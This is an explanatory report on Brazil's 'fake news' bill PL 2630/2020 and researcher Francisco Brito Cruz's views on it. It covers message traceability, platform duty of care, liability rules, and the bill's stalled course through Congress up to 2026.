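# Francisco Brito Cruz on Brazil's "fake news" bill, PL 2630/2020

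## What was PL 2630/2020, and who is Francisco Brito Cruz?

PL 2630/2020 is a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) on social networks and messaging apps, officially titled the Brazilian Law on Freedom, Responsibility and Transparency on the Internet. The press called it the "fake news bill", and its opponents called it the "censorship bill". It started in the Senate in 2020 as a measure against disinformation and grew in the Chamber of Deputies into Brazil's main proposal for regulating digital platforms. The Chamber never held a final vote on it. Francisco Brito Cruz, a lawyer and researcher, directed InternetLab, a São Paulo think tank on human rights and technology, while Congress was debating the bill.

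### The Marco Civil and its Article 19

When the bill appeared, Brazil already had a general internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965/2014), which sets users' rights and the basic rules on who is legally responsible for what people post. The Ministry of Justice and a law school, Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV), began drafting it in public in 2009, and the first round drew more than 800 contributions. President Dilma Rousseff signed it on 23 April 2014.

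Most of the argument about platforms is about Article 19. Suppose someone posts a defamatory video. That person is liable from the start. The victim can complain to the platform, which may take the video down under its own terms of service but owes no damages if it leaves it up. To create a legal duty to remove the video, the victim needs a court order, which a small-claims court can issue. The order must identify the material clearly enough for the platform to find it. The platform becomes liable for the harm only if it then fails to remove the video within the deadline and the technical limits of its service.

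This rule has two exceptions. Article 19 leaves copyright to a separate law, and until Congress passes one, the ordinary copyright statute applies. Article 21 requires no court order for nudity or private sexual acts published without the consent of the people shown. A platform becomes liable if it does not act diligently after receiving a notice from the person depicted or their legal representative.

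The need for a court order is also the main complaint against Article 19. Emerson Wendt, a police chief from Rio Grande do Sul, told a congressional inquiry in 2019 that an order there could take 30 to 60 days. Wendt argued that by then a cyberbullying post has spread too far to recall, and that the law should treat such posts much as it treats intimate images. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Parlamentar Mista de Inquérito* (2019), the official transcript of the hearing, records the exchange. Brito Cruz was the other witness.

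Brito Cruz raised the opposite concern in an interview for the Skoll Foundation's *Skoll World Forum Interviews* (2024). He said a platform that is liable for its users' posts may base removals on how a judge would rule and what a lawsuit would cost, rather than on whether a post is harmful, and delete legitimate material to be safe. Money that could have gone into training systems to detect abusive content in Portuguese would go to lawyers instead. He offered no data for this prediction about incentives. It also doesn't refute Wendt's point about delay. Article 19 stayed unchanged while the bill was moving through Congress, and the Supreme Federal Court (STF) narrowed it only in 2025.

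### The bill's course, 2020 to 2026

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the bill on 13 May 2020, and the Senate passed it on 30 June by 44 votes to 32. Senator Angelo Coronel wrote the report that the Senate approved, according to Congresso em Foco, a political news site. The approved text included the traceability rule, which would have required messaging apps to keep records that could be used to trace a forwarded message to its origin. The Chamber of Deputies received the text on 3 July. Because the bill began in the Senate, any changes the Chamber made would need a final vote there before the bill went to the president.

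The bill stalled in the Chamber for more than six months. Barbosa, a commentator on the debate, attributed the delay to a change in the Chamber's leadership, new political alliances and an annulled referral to committees. Arthur Lira, the Chamber's new president, then sent the bill to a special working group instead of through the ordinary committees. The Chamber published the act creating the group in its gazette of 23 June 2021 (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021). The act named Bruna Furlan as coordinator and Orlando Silva as rapporteur (the legislator who drafts and negotiates the text), and gave the group 90 days from its first sitting, with the option of an extension. The group began work in early July.

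The next step was the urgency procedure, a vote that sends a bill straight to the full house. Congresso em Foco reported that the request won 249 of the 257 votes it needed in April 2022, and that the main resistance came from the big tech lobby and supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro. The bill went back to the working group instead of being shelved.

A year later, under President Lula, the Chamber tried again. On 25 April 2023 it approved urgency by 238 votes to 192 and set the vote on the bill itself for 2 May. The request passed with fewer yes votes than the one that failed in 2022, probably because the Chamber's rules allow more than one kind of urgency request, and not all of them need an absolute majority of the 513 deputies. Over the next week, Google and others campaigned openly against the bill. When the session of 2 May opened, Silva asked for a postponement, saying he needed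 time to study late suggestions from three parties. The leaders of the largest blocs agreed, and the Chamber never held the vote.

Accounts differ on whether the Chamber set the bill aside in April or June 2024 because it did so in two steps. On 9 April, Lira announced that party leaders had agreed to give the bill to a new working group, which could redesign it, and Silva lost control of the bill. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato do Presidente de 5/6/2024* (2024) created the group on 5 June. The group had 90 days, with one possible extension of the same length, so its mandate could have run until early December.

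The reason for the April decision is less clear. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s delay on internet regulation bill fuels far-right hate speech* identifies the immediate trigger as Elon Musk's attack on the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, whom Musk accused of illegally blocking accounts on X. Silva lost the post three days later, which is consistent with that explanation, but the bill was in trouble well before Musk spoke. Congresso em Foco traces the blockage to conservative deputies, who had held up a vote on the substance since 2023.

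In 2025 the government made social media regulation a priority again, but it took up a different bill, PL 4691/2024, by Silas Câmara, who led the evangelical caucus. There has been no report since then that PL 2630/2020 was rejected or formally shelved, so in 2026 it is best described as pending but inactive. In July 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Big techs usam PL das Fake News como fantasma contra regulação* (2026), lobbyists were invoking it as a "ghost" to frighten deputies away from a bill on digital markets.

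Congress has meanwhile moved on to narrower projects. The Chamber has passed a bill on the economic regulation of big tech companies that could put them under Cade, the competition authority, and the bill now goes to the Senate (Panho, 2026, *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs*). A separate proposal on social networks in elections has stalled. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's current president, had promised a vote by mid-November, but the working group never met, and nothing is expected before 2027, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (2026).

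### Brito Cruz's career

Brito Cruz earned his law degree, master's and doctorate at the University of São Paulo. As a student, he won first place in a 2011 FGV law school prize on the Marco Civil, then still a draft. He founded a research group on law, internet and society at the university in 2012 and spent part of 2013 as a visiting researcher at Berkeley. InternetLab has operated as a non-profit since 2014. His doctoral thesis, defended in June 2019, was about how digital media had changed political campaigning. In 2020 he published a book, *Novo jogo, velhas regras* ("New game, old rules").

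He no longer runs InternetLab. Costa (2025), in *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President's Advisory Council*, reported that Fernanda Campagnucci was its executive director by August 2025. Pages that still give him the title, such as Tech Policy Press' *Chico Brito Cruz*, are out of date. His most recent biography, *Francisco Brito Cruz*, is on the website of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, NGOs and academics that he joined in 2025. It describes him as co-founder of InternetLab and a professor on FGV's postgraduate programme in digital law in São Paulo.

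### What he told Congress in 2019

Brito Cruz gave the fullest early statement of his views on 19 November 2019, almost six months before the bill was introduced, when he testified to a joint congressional inquiry into fake news. Congress had opened the inquiry that September. According to Congresso Nacional's *Relatório Final*, its mandate covered cyberattacks on democracy, fake profiles in the 2018 elections, cyberbullying and the online grooming of children. Senator Angelo Coronel chaired the session, and Senator Alessandro Vieira attended. Within eight months, Vieira had written the bill and Coronel had steered it through the Senate.

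He told them that his presentation drew on his doctorate and InternetLab's research. Its central claim was that Brazil's election rules belonged to the age of television, when television was the country's main source of political information and campaign marketers built one story for everybody. Now anyone can publish, and a campaign is a network that anyone can join. He compared it to a football match where the fence is gone and the crowd can walk onto the pitch. Some of those who run on are paid by the team, some are its friends, and some have never spoken to it but work toward the same goal. He also rejected the idea that politicians now speak directly to the people, because the platforms' commercial and technical choices shape what reaches them.

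He therefore criticised electoral law for assuming that everyone can recognise an election advert. That was true on television, but online a voter's spontaneous post and a piece of propaganda may look the same. Legislators and courts had responded mostly with content removal and liability. He called these an important remedy, but not the only one, and warned that a remedy becomes a poison if the dose keeps rising. He added that InternetLab's surveys of case law showed courts overprotecting the honour and reputation of individuals and underprotecting vulnerable groups, but he gave no figures for this in his opening statement.

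Of his eight recommendations, three matter most for the later fight over PL 2630/2020.

- Content control should not be the only bet. He accepted it for cases such as images of child sexual exploitation, but wanted to keep it to a minimum and combine it with rules that ignore what a message says: rules against bots, against networks of pages that hide a common owner, and against the abuse of personal data, whichever side benefits.
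- Platforms owed transparency before any discussion of regulating them. They should disclose who pays for a promoted post, how much, on what terms and for which audience, and they should explain why they take content down.
- Legislators should argue less about consequences and more about values, since political scientists have tried for decades to measure what changes votes and still find it very hard.

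The last of these is principled and also convenient, because it lets Congress act against bots without first proving that they swung an election. But without an estimate of the harm, legislators have trouble judging how much restriction is justified, and Brito Cruz did not address that problem.

He closed by suggesting, as the start of a long debate, that candidates should perhaps be liable for running their campaigns imprudently, even where they do not control everyone who joins in. He compared them to a football club that is punished for imprudence when it seats 300 visiting fans, unprotected, among 5,000 home supporters and the visitors get beaten up. The proposal resembles a duty of care, but he applied it to candidates, not platforms.

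### InternetLab's role and its money

In a 2024 Skoll Foundation interview, Brito Cruz was asked how technology companies respond to InternetLab. He said that in its field "we are not the frontliners" and that others see it more as a group of diplomats. He explained that InternetLab often defends the same position as the companies when a government demands user data without a court order, but on other subjects it presses them for more information, transparency and action. He acknowledged that diplomats are heard only because more confrontational groups exist.

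His main example of pressing companies came from the 2022 election. He said YouTube's rule against harmful conspiracy theories, written with the American QAnon movement in mind, was too narrow to use against false claims that Brazil's electoral authorities were rigging the vote. InternetLab and others pushed for rules that would fit Brazil. He did not claim a clear victory, and said companies never "give you the receipt" for a concession. That makes his account of InternetLab's influence hard to check from outside.

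The same companies have also paid for some of its work. InternetLab lists WhatsApp among its project funders for 2025, and Google, Meta and TikTok as former funders. Its institutional funders for 2025 are the Ford Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. The Skoll Foundation is also a former funder, which makes the 2024 interview a friendly setting. One Ford grant, of $500,000, ran from February 2019 to January 2021, according to Ford Foundation's *General support to conduct research on disinformation, algorithmic transparency and decision making*, and so covered the months when the Senate passed the bill. A second, of $800,000, runs from November 2024 to October 2028.

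InternetLab names its corporate funders but not the amounts they gave, and it gives no dates for former funders, so its list doesn't show whether Google or Meta was funding it while Congress debated the bill. Their interests did overlap with InternetLab's. Meta owns WhatsApp, which the traceability rule would have burdened more than almost any other service. This doesn't show that money shaped InternetLab's positions, and digital rights groups commonly insist on a court order before companies hand over user data. But it is a reason to judge Brito Cruz's arguments on their merits wherever they match what the companies wanted.

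Neither his opening statement in 2019 nor the 2024 interview mentions PL 2630/2020. This report therefore has to draw his views on the bill from press interviews, opinion articles and papers, several of which he signed with colleagues. InternetLab's institutional positions are not necessarily his own.

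## What did he object to in the Senate's text, and what did he make of the Chamber's?

Brito Cruz objected mainly to the Senate text's traceability rule. Article 10 required messaging apps to keep metadata, the record of who sent a message and when, but not to read the messages.

### How Article 10 would have worked

ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, quotes the article in full in a report arguing against it. The rule worked like this:

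- A message counted as mass-forwarded once more than five users had sent it, within 15 days, to groups, broadcast lists or similar channels.
- If it had reached fewer than 1,000 users in total, the app had no duty to keep the records and had to destroy them.
- If it had reached 1,000 or more, the app had to keep a record for three months of who had forwarded it in this way, the date and time of each forward, and the total number of recipients.
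- Access required a court order, and the records could serve only as evidence in criminal cases about the mass forwarding of illegal content.

The duty applied only to apps with more than 2 million users, according to *Rastreabilidade, metadados e direitos fundamentais* (Aguiar, Bioni and colleagues, 2021), a technical note from the research association Data Privacy Brasil.

Suppose Davi records a false audio clip about a candidate and sends it privately to Ana. On Monday Ana forwards it to a group with 150 other members. One sender and 150 recipients are well below both thresholds. By Saturday five more people have each forwarded the clip to a different group of 200. Six users have sent it to groups, and if nobody belongs to two of those groups, it has reached 1,150 people. The app must keep the six names, the six times and the total for three months. If the groups overlapped and only 900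 different people received the clip, the app would have to delete all of these records.

To name Ana on Saturday, the app must have logged her post on Monday, before anyone could tell that it would spread. It would therefore have to log every message sent to any group. Ana's is the earliest name in the record. Davi made the clip, but he doesn't appear because he sent it to one person and never posted it to a group.

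The app also has to detect that six people sent the same clip, without listening to it. ITS Rio expects the app would use a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical copies have the same code. The strongest encrypted apps avoid attaching such codes to messages, because whoever relays a message could match its code to known content and work out what people are sending.

ITS Rio overstates its case in places. It says in its summary that the rule would mean storing all messages, including private ones, but accepts in its technical section that an app could, in theory, send identifiers to the company only for messages posted to groups. That narrower version would still cover every family, church and work group on the app.

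### His objection

In a March 2023 interview with the Brazilian news agency Agência Pública, Brito Cruz said the apps would have to keep data on every message, because nobody knows in advance which one a court will judge illegal. He argued that storing all this data invites abuse.

"All of them" is accurate for what the apps would have had to collect, but it overstates what they would have kept, because the 1,000-user threshold would have let them discard most records after 15 days. The records kept for three months would still have been mostly of lawful messages, since jokes, prayers and school notices also go viral.

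He had been uneasy about the article since the Senate passed it. In a July newspaper column, *Enganos e desenganos na lei das 'fake news'*, the journalism professor Bucci (2020) reported that Brito Cruz saw privacy risks in Article 7 and especially in Article 10. Bucci gave this only one sentence and did not include Brito Cruz's reasons. Bucci himself thought these risks were smaller than the ones senators had already removed, but not negligible.

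Bucci described both articles as being about identifying users. EFF's *Nota técnica da Electronic Frontier Foundation sobre o PL 2630/2020* (2023), from an American digital rights group, treats Article 7 as being about identification and Articles 10 and 11 as being about tracing. Senator Angelo Coronel, the Senate's rapporteur, at first wanted everyone to show an identity document when opening an account. He dropped this under pressure, but a power to demand identification in particular cases survived. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, objected that a complaint alone could trigger this power, as could a court order or signs of an inauthentic account. People could then use complaints to unmask someone they disliked.

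Brito Cruz's 2019 testimony to the congressional inquiry suggests why Article 7 would have bothered him. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he argued that the Constitution allows pseudonyms. He saw no harm in a person writing under an invented name, but thought it very harmful for one person to run 500 such profiles as if they were different people. Coronel, by contrast, told Congresso em Foco that the Constitution prohibits anonymity. The two readings can be reconciled if a court can lift the pseudonym when there is good reason to suspect an offence. Brito Cruz held that position in 2019, when he called the Marco Civil's requirement of well-founded suspicion fundamental and said that without it no secrecy on the internet would have survived.

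InternetLab published more detailed work on the bill in 2020, which it lists in its *Relatório Anual 2020* (2021). Its researchers interviewed specialists about the privacy risks of the messaging rule for *Rastrear o Viral* ("Tracing the Viral"). It also published a set of recommendations that favoured action against abusive or inauthentic behaviour over making social networks filter content. Both are institutional positions, but the recommendations are probably closer to his own, since InternetLab says that significant parts of them were inspired by its reports and his doctoral thesis.

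The obvious risk of such a store is leaks, and ITS Rio warns that a central database gives attackers a single target. Aguiar and colleagues worry more about ordinary users. They argue that keeping records on everyone treats the whole population as suspects, and that people speak less freely when they fear someone is compiling their opinions. They cite the EU's top court, which struck down a European data retention directive partly because it was vague about access and did not confine retention to serious crimes. Article 10 was better on access because it required a court order, but it applied to "illegal content" in general, not just serious crimes.

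Coronel's examples in the Congresso em Foco interview were mostly about people who wanted to find out who had attacked their reputations. Defamation is a crime in Brazil, and Brito Cruz had told Coronel's inquiry that Brazilian courts overprotect honour and reputation. If he was right, a politician could lawfully have used Article 10, with a judge's approval, to get the names of people who shared a hostile message.

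### Does his argument answer the case for tracing?

In the interview, days before the Senate vote, Coronel called tracing a pillar of the bill. He claimed that investigators have no other way of reaching the offender, and challenged any technology expert to prove him wrong. He also claimed that the data already exist, so the bill would collect nothing new.

The second claim is mistaken. ITS Rio points out that the Signal Protocol, which many messaging apps use for encryption, does not include the original author's identity in a message, and that apps using it do not by default keep records of who wrote to whom. A company's servers may briefly handle some of this information to deliver a message, which is different from storing it for months.

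Evidence from Miguel Freitas, an engineer at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, makes the first claim harder to dismiss. Senado Federal's *13ª* (2019), the transcript of a hearing held eight days after Brito Cruz testified, records Freitas's explanation of how WhatsApp handled photos, videos, audio and documents. The sender's phone encrypted the file and uploaded it to a company server. The message carried only the file's web address and the key to unlock it. When the recipient forwarded the message, the phone passed on the same address and key and uploaded nothing. Users could see the difference, because a new video showed a progress circle while a forwarded one went through at once.

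So if copies in many groups share one address, they all came from a single upload. Freitas tested this on data collected around the 2018 election from 277 political groups with public invitations. The data covered 799,000 messages, 15,000 participants and 120,000 images. He examined 16 false items. One image, a faked conversation between the presidential candidate Fernando Haddad and an ally, had the same address in every group where it appeared. With a court order, investigators could have asked WhatsApp who uploaded it.

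In the example above, Davi's audio file keeps its address when Ana forwards it, so this method could find him, while Article 10 would miss him. The method also needs much less data, since the company would log only uploads instead of every forward.

The method has limits, some of which Freitas acknowledged. Some of the images he studied did not keep the same address, probably because people had picked them up on another platform and uploaded them again. He chose his 16 cases partly because they were easy to trace, so they don't show how often the method would work. A plain text message has no file to trace. WhatsApp had also said it kept no upload records, which Freitas thought might breach the Marco Civil's duty to store access logs for six months.

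Brito Cruz's timing argument also applies to Freitas's scheme, because the company would have to log every upload before knowing which ones mattered. But it applies equally to the access logs that the Marco Civil already requires, and taken literally it would rule those out too. The argument therefore needs some account of how much advance storage is too much. Aguiar and colleagues argue that the Marco Civil deliberately limited which records companies must keep, because the more data a law makes them store on everyone, the harder it is to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Article 10 looks excessive by that standard. An upload log is a closer call, which the 2023 argument does not resolve.

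His argument also addresses the drawbacks of tracing without settling whether investigators need it. The better reply to Coronel on that point is that Article 10 would often have failed. ITS Rio notes that a private message followed by a post to a group restarts the chain, and Aguiar and colleagues add that videos and screenshots move between platforms, which can make the author impossible to identify. They expect professional operators to learn to evade the system, while journalists, activists and ordinary users remain in the records.

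Both groups would target the mass-messaging business through its money or the personal data it uses. Brito Cruz had made a similar point in 2019, when he said that nobody can send messages in bulk without phone numbers, and that anyone with some cash could buy a list of them in Santa Efigênia, a district of São Paulo. He thought existing election rules on address lists were the right starting point. But this approach works best against paid operations and would do little to identify a volunteer who starts a rumour.

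### What replaced it

By the time of the 2023 interview, Brito Cruz considered the Senate's rule no longer under consideration because Orlando Silva's text for the Chamber had replaced it with two other measures. Formally, this was slightly premature, since the Senate would still have had the final say.

One measure limited mass forwarding and the size of groups, which an app can do without recording who said what. This could work because, as Freitas showed at his hearing, a false story spreads when people who belong to several groups carry it from one to the next. Its reach depends on how many groups each person can forward to at once and how many people are in them. Someone who can forward to five groups of 200 reaches up to 1,000 people in one step, but at most 200 if the limit is one group.

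It also fits something Brito Cruz had told the inquiry, that a company can't remove a WhatsApp message as it could a post on a public page, because the message is already on the recipient's phone. Slowing its spread beforehand is one of the few options left. But the limit slows all messages equally, including a flood warning or a call to a lawful protest. WhatsApp already had a forwarding limit of five in 2020, as Coronel himself pointed out, so the new element was putting such limits into law.

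The other measure was targeted retention, which Brito Cruz compared to a wiretap. Once investigators identify a suspect, the app starts keeping that person's metadata. It doesn't keep anyone else's, which removes his objection to Article 10.

Versions of the idea had been circulating for some time. Aguiar and colleagues compared four proposals and rated Article 10 among the two most intrusive. They ranked a targeted scheme by Flávia Lefèvre and Diego Canabarro in the middle because it let authorities have records preserved without first going to a judge. They preferred a proposal that a commission of jurists had presented to the Chamber in September 2020. That proposal required a court order from the start, allowed at most two extensions and set a 15-day limit for deleting the records.

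A wiretap's weakness is that it collects nothing from before the order. If the police obtain an order against Ana on Saturday, they can see whom she messages from then on, but not whom she messaged the Monday before. A wiretap is useful against people who spread falsehoods regularly, and it could capture private messages like Davi's that Article 10 would have missed. It can't answer Coronel's original question of who started a rumour that has already spread widely. The Chamber gave up some ability to investigate the past to avoid keeping records on everyone, which was the right choice on Brito Cruz's reasoning.

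### Transparency and users' rights

Silva's text covered far more than messaging. An earlier version, from March 2022, already amounted to the biggest change to Brazilian internet law in almost a decade, according to ITS Rio's *9 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022). Brito Cruz liked much of what Silva had added or kept.

He welcomed transparency reports, in which platforms regularly publish information about how they moderate content, and rights for users whose posts a platform restricts. These rights usually require the platform to tell users what it did and why, and to let them challenge the decision. He had asked for much of this in 2019, arguing that removing a post may restrict someone's freedom of expression.

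Support for transparency came from well beyond digital rights groups. *Nota Técnica PL 2630/20* (2021), from Aner, the national association of magazine publishers, called it extremely important to impose transparency on social networks and messaging services. Publishers had their own reasons to support this, since they compete with the platforms for advertising.

How far transparency should go is less clear. Brito Cruz was cautious when the inquiry's rapporteur asked him in 2019 about public audits of algorithms, because an audit could expose trade secrets and users' personal data. He wanted to handle the question through data protection law. InternetLab warned in 2020 against applying a single set of rules to the whole internet, because rules designed to fight disinformation could harm what it called knowledge platforms.

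He also approved of labels for advertising and automated accounts. In his 2019 evidence, he explained that an automated account can be useful, for example by tracking bills in Congress, but becomes a problem when it doesn't disclose that it is automated. Labels on advertising would address his 2019 complaint that propaganda is hard to recognise online. Labels let readers judge a message for themselves, without anyone else having to decide whether it is true. But people who run hidden networks will not label them, so the rule depends on platforms being able to detect those networks.

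He also welcomed the text's rules on how the state itself uses social media. Coronel had argued in 2020 for keeping government business on official accounts and private politics on personal ones, at a time when critics accused President Bolsonaro of using an official account for personal opinions. The line is hard to draw in practice, since a president may have a larger audience on a personal account and announce policy there first.

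### Payment for journalism and parliamentary immunity

Brito Cruz had doubts about two other provisions. One would have made platforms pay for journalism that circulates on their services. Its supporters point to the income that news companies have lost. Bucci wrote that platforms had taken most of the advertising money that once went to these companies. Supporters can also argue that if reporting helps to counter disinformation, platforms that profit from distributing that reporting should help to fund it. Google was among the provision's opponents.

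Brito Cruz accepted much of this diagnosis. He told the inquiry in 2019 that reporting is expensive and that news companies had to compete with technology giants for advertising. But he also described partisan websites that look like newspapers and produce propaganda, which suggests a difficulty with the remedy. A law that pays for journalism has to define who counts as a journalist. A loose definition would send money to those sites, while a strict one would give some authority the power to decide which outlets are genuine. He was not discussing this provision in 2019, so this may not be the reason for doubt he had in mind in 2023.

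The other provision extended parliamentary immunity to social media. Brazil's Constitution protects deputies and senators from civil and criminal liability for their opinions, words and votes. ITS Rio put the provision first among its nine concerns about the 2022 text, because platforms would find it harder to moderate what members of Congress post. The argument for it is that much political debate now takes place on a few private services, and a foreign company should not be able to silence someone Brazilians elected.

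The worry about removals without reasons or appeal is fair, but the bill already gave all users rights that addressed it. Constitutional immunity protects legislators from lawsuits and prosecution. Extending it to platforms' rules would give them a privilege that other users lack, in a bill meant to fight disinformation and on which they themselves were voting. It also fits badly with Brito Cruz's 2019 call for Congress to adopt rules that apply to everyone, whichever side they are on.

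## What duties did he think platforms should have, and who should enforce them?

Brito Cruz wanted the law to have an independent regulator assess how well a platform runs its moderation as a whole, not whether it made the right decision on each post. He argued for this in the March 2023 interview with Agência Pública, the month before Orlando Silva filed the text that the Chamber nearly voted on. Silva's text adopted much of this approach but added liability for individual posts and named no regulator.

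### The April 2023 text

The government added a duty of care to the bill. Such a duty obliges a company to take reasonable steps against certain harms but does not require it to prevent them all. After rioters attacked the seats of government in Brasília on 8 January 2023, the government considered imposing the duty by provisional measure, which has the force of law as soon as the president issues it but lapses if Congress does not approve it in time. It then chose to use the bill instead, and in April it sent the Chamber a substitute text of 59 articles, according to IDP (2023), a law school in Brasília.

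A provisional measure would have been faster but would have put new rules on speech into force before Congress debated them. President Bolsonaro had used the same instrument in September 2021 for the opposite purpose, to stop platforms from removing posts or accounts without a "just cause" listed in law. Costa, Brito Cruz and colleagues (2025) recall that episode in *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil* as a warning of what a government might do with power over moderation.

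The text in Silva (2023), in *Parecer proferido em Plenário ao Projeto de Lei nº 2.630, de 2020*, applied to social networks, search engines and messaging apps with more than 10 million monthly users in Brazil. Its main rules were these:

- **Article 7** required platforms to assess the "systemic risks" created by their design and algorithms, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks included the spread of illegal content and threats to elections, children, public health and freedom of expression. Article 8 then required reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce them, such as changing a recommendation system.
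- **Article 11** required platforms to work diligently against illegal content in seven categories: crimes against the democratic state, terrorism, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, crimes against children, racism, violence against women, and breaches of health rules during a public health emergency. Any evaluation had to look at the platform's efforts as a whole, never at isolated cases.
- **Article 6** made platforms jointly liable for harm from users' content in two situations: when the platform had been paid to promote the content, and when it breached its duty of care during a "security protocol".

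A security protocol was an emergency regime lasting up to 30 days, which could be extended. An authority could start one when a systemic risk was imminent or a platform's response was negligent or insufficient. The authority had to give reasons and name the platforms and subjects covered. During the protocol, a platform could owe damages for content on those subjects if it knew about the content, and a user's report was enough to prove knowledge.

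Suppose someone posts a video encouraging attacks on schools. Ordinarily, the platform would owe damages for leaving it up only if it disobeyed a court order, because the bill kept Article 19 as the general rule. The video could still be part of the evidence that the platform moderated poorly. If the platform had sold the user a promotion for the video, it would share liability for the harm. It could also share liability if a protocol on violence against children was in force and another user had reported the video.

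IAB (2023), an opinion from the Brazilian lawyers' institute, welcomed Article 6 as the provision that made the bill's aims concrete. But it quoted the duty-of-care rule without the last words, which limited the rule to the duration of a protocol. The omission makes the rule look like permanent liability for any breach, much harsher than what Silva wrote.

### Why he resisted liability for each post

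In the March interview, Brito Cruz argued that making platforms liable for judging content also gives them the power to judge it. He thought Brazilian law on unlawful speech was too unsettled to guide them, and gave the example of someone who says the armed forces should be abolished.

A lawyer with time to think would probably find that post legal, since the Penal Code punishes the *violent* abolition of the democratic state and the post proposes no violence. But a moderator in early 2023 would have had far less time to decide and more reason to delete it, weeks after a riot whose participants had called for military intervention.

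Platforms already judge speech under their own terms of service, however, and Article 19 lets them, so liability would not create this power. His argument is easier to defend in a narrower form. Liability would push platforms towards the over-cautious removal he also warned of in his 2024 Skoll interview, and would make them interpret criminal law as well as their own rules.

His alternative, systemic oversight, drew on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA protects platforms from liability for content they don't know about, and separately requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Regulators can penalise a company that neglects these duties without making it liable for its users' posts.

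Direct liability and systemic regulation give companies different incentives. If a platform received 100,000 reports of racist incitement in a month and wrongly left 2,000 of the posts online, each of those 2,000 could lead to a lawsuit under direct liability, and the company could lower its risk by deleting everything doubtful. A systemic regulator could also count the lawful posts the company deleted by mistake, and ask how long decisions took and whether enough moderators understood Portuguese. An overall error rate of 2% might be acceptable, or the platform might be failing completely in one type of case.

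Brito Cruz thought these duties should build on the Marco Civil. He wanted an independent regulator to oversee compliance with them, because otherwise courts would have to act as experts on social media. A judge usually sees one dispute at a time, with evidence chosen by the two sides, and can't easily learn from that how a recommendation system affects millions of people.

### The case for direct liability

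Others thought platforms should bear more liability than this. In Desinformante (2023), a special report on platform regulation, a specialist named Campos argued that companies that arrange other people's content according to their own preferences should have additional duties over the flow of that content. According to Silva's report on the bill, Márcio Novaes, president of the broadcasters' association Abratel, went further, telling a 2021 hearing that platforms should take on responsibilities similar to those of traditional media.

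Campos has a point that a platform does more than store a post when it recommends it to a million people. But a newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, while a platform ranks most posts without anyone at the company having read them. Treating platforms like newspapers would require them to screen everything in advance, and Brito Cruz's worry about private power applies most strongly to that screening. Duties over the ranking system, like those in Article 7, suit the recommendation Campos describes better than damages for each post.

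Paid promotion is the hardest case for Brito Cruz because platforms take money for it, can review it before publication and handle far fewer adverts than ordinary posts. The Sala de Articulação contra a Desinformação, a coalition of civil society and academic groups, agreed in March 2023 that platforms should be liable for boosted content. His argument about unsettled law still applies to boosted political opinions, but it is much weaker for fraudulent adverts, which platforms can refuse to run.

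In 2024, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issued rules that made platforms directly and jointly liable if they did not immediately remove certain kinds of content during an election, including hate speech and false claims that threaten the electoral process. Costa and colleagues trace this provision almost word for word to amendments that Justice Alexandre de Moraes and the TSE had proposed for PL 2630/2020. They doubt that it fits the election statute it is supposed to implement, which has the same court-order rule as the Marco Civil. They also found no penalty in electoral legislation for violating the provision.

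### Barata's criticism of the bill

The free speech scholar Joan Barata argued in *Regulating Online Platforms Beyond the Marco Civil in Brazil* (2023) that Article 6 created strict liability, under which platforms could owe damages for speech they never knew about. Barata also objected that an unidentified authority could use a vaguely defined protocol to dictate moderation decisions. The DSA has crisis protocols too, but a platform that fails to follow one doesn't lose its immunity for users' content.

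Some of Barata's criticism is overstated. Barata wrote that the bill focused only on harms and required no assessment of human rights, but Article 7 required platforms to analyse risks to freedom of expression. Article 13 required proof that the platform knew about the content, so Barata's description fits paid promotion but not the protocol. That requirement was weak, however, because any user could satisfy it by filing a report. A platform facing thousands of reports during a protocol would have had a strong incentive to delete content before reviewing it, as Brito Cruz feared.

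Barata was right about the missing authority. The text left later regulation to settle important details of the risk assessments, researchers' access to data, the protocol and users' reports, but didn't say who would write that regulation. Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann (2025) make a similar criticism when they summarize the bill in *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms*, saying it gave no details of supervision or of the regulator's design.

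Barata's most difficult question for Brito Cruz is how a regulator can fairly assess a platform's overall strategy against illegal content under systemic oversight, even if nobody judges the platform on isolated cases. The regulator still has to decide what counts as illegal. If the law is too unsettled for a platform to classify one post about the armed forces, it is just as unsettled for a million such posts.

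Systemic oversight reduces this problem. A regulator can publish guidance on doubtful categories, treat reasonable mistakes as normal and penalise a company for deleting too much. None of that is possible when a company owes damages for a single wrong decision. But this approach works only if the regulator wants to protect lawful speech, so the case for it depends on the regulator's independence.

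### Administrative duties and civil liability

Brito Cruz developed the idea in 2025 with Beatriz Kira of the University of Sussex and Ivar Hartmann of Insper, a São Paulo university, in a project funded by the British Academy. Their January brief reports on a workshop they held in November 2024 with 28 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. Most of the opinions in the brief therefore belong to unnamed participants, and readers can't tell which ones Brito Cruz shared.

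Several participants argued that removing individual posts or accounts after a court order can't deal with systemic risks. They cited Pablo Marçal, an influencer who ran for mayor of São Paulo in 2024. After repeated court orders against his profiles, he opened a third one, which gained nearly a million followers in two hours. Others feared that a vague duty of care would lead platforms to remove too much content.

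When one participant said that a new regulator might duplicate the work of the courts, the three authors gave their own view that this seemed to confuse civil liability with administrative liability. Courts handle civil liability by ordering compensation for people who have been harmed. Administrative liability concerns whether a company has followed the rules of its sector, and the authors thought it would need a sectoral regulator.

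The August brief, written with Ramon Costa, grounds this distinction in Brazilian law. The four authors reviewed 58 legal works and found two kinds of duty. An *obligation of means* requires proper conduct, and a company can breach it before anyone is hurt. A company breaches an *obligation of result* if a particular harm happens, however hard it tried to prevent that harm.

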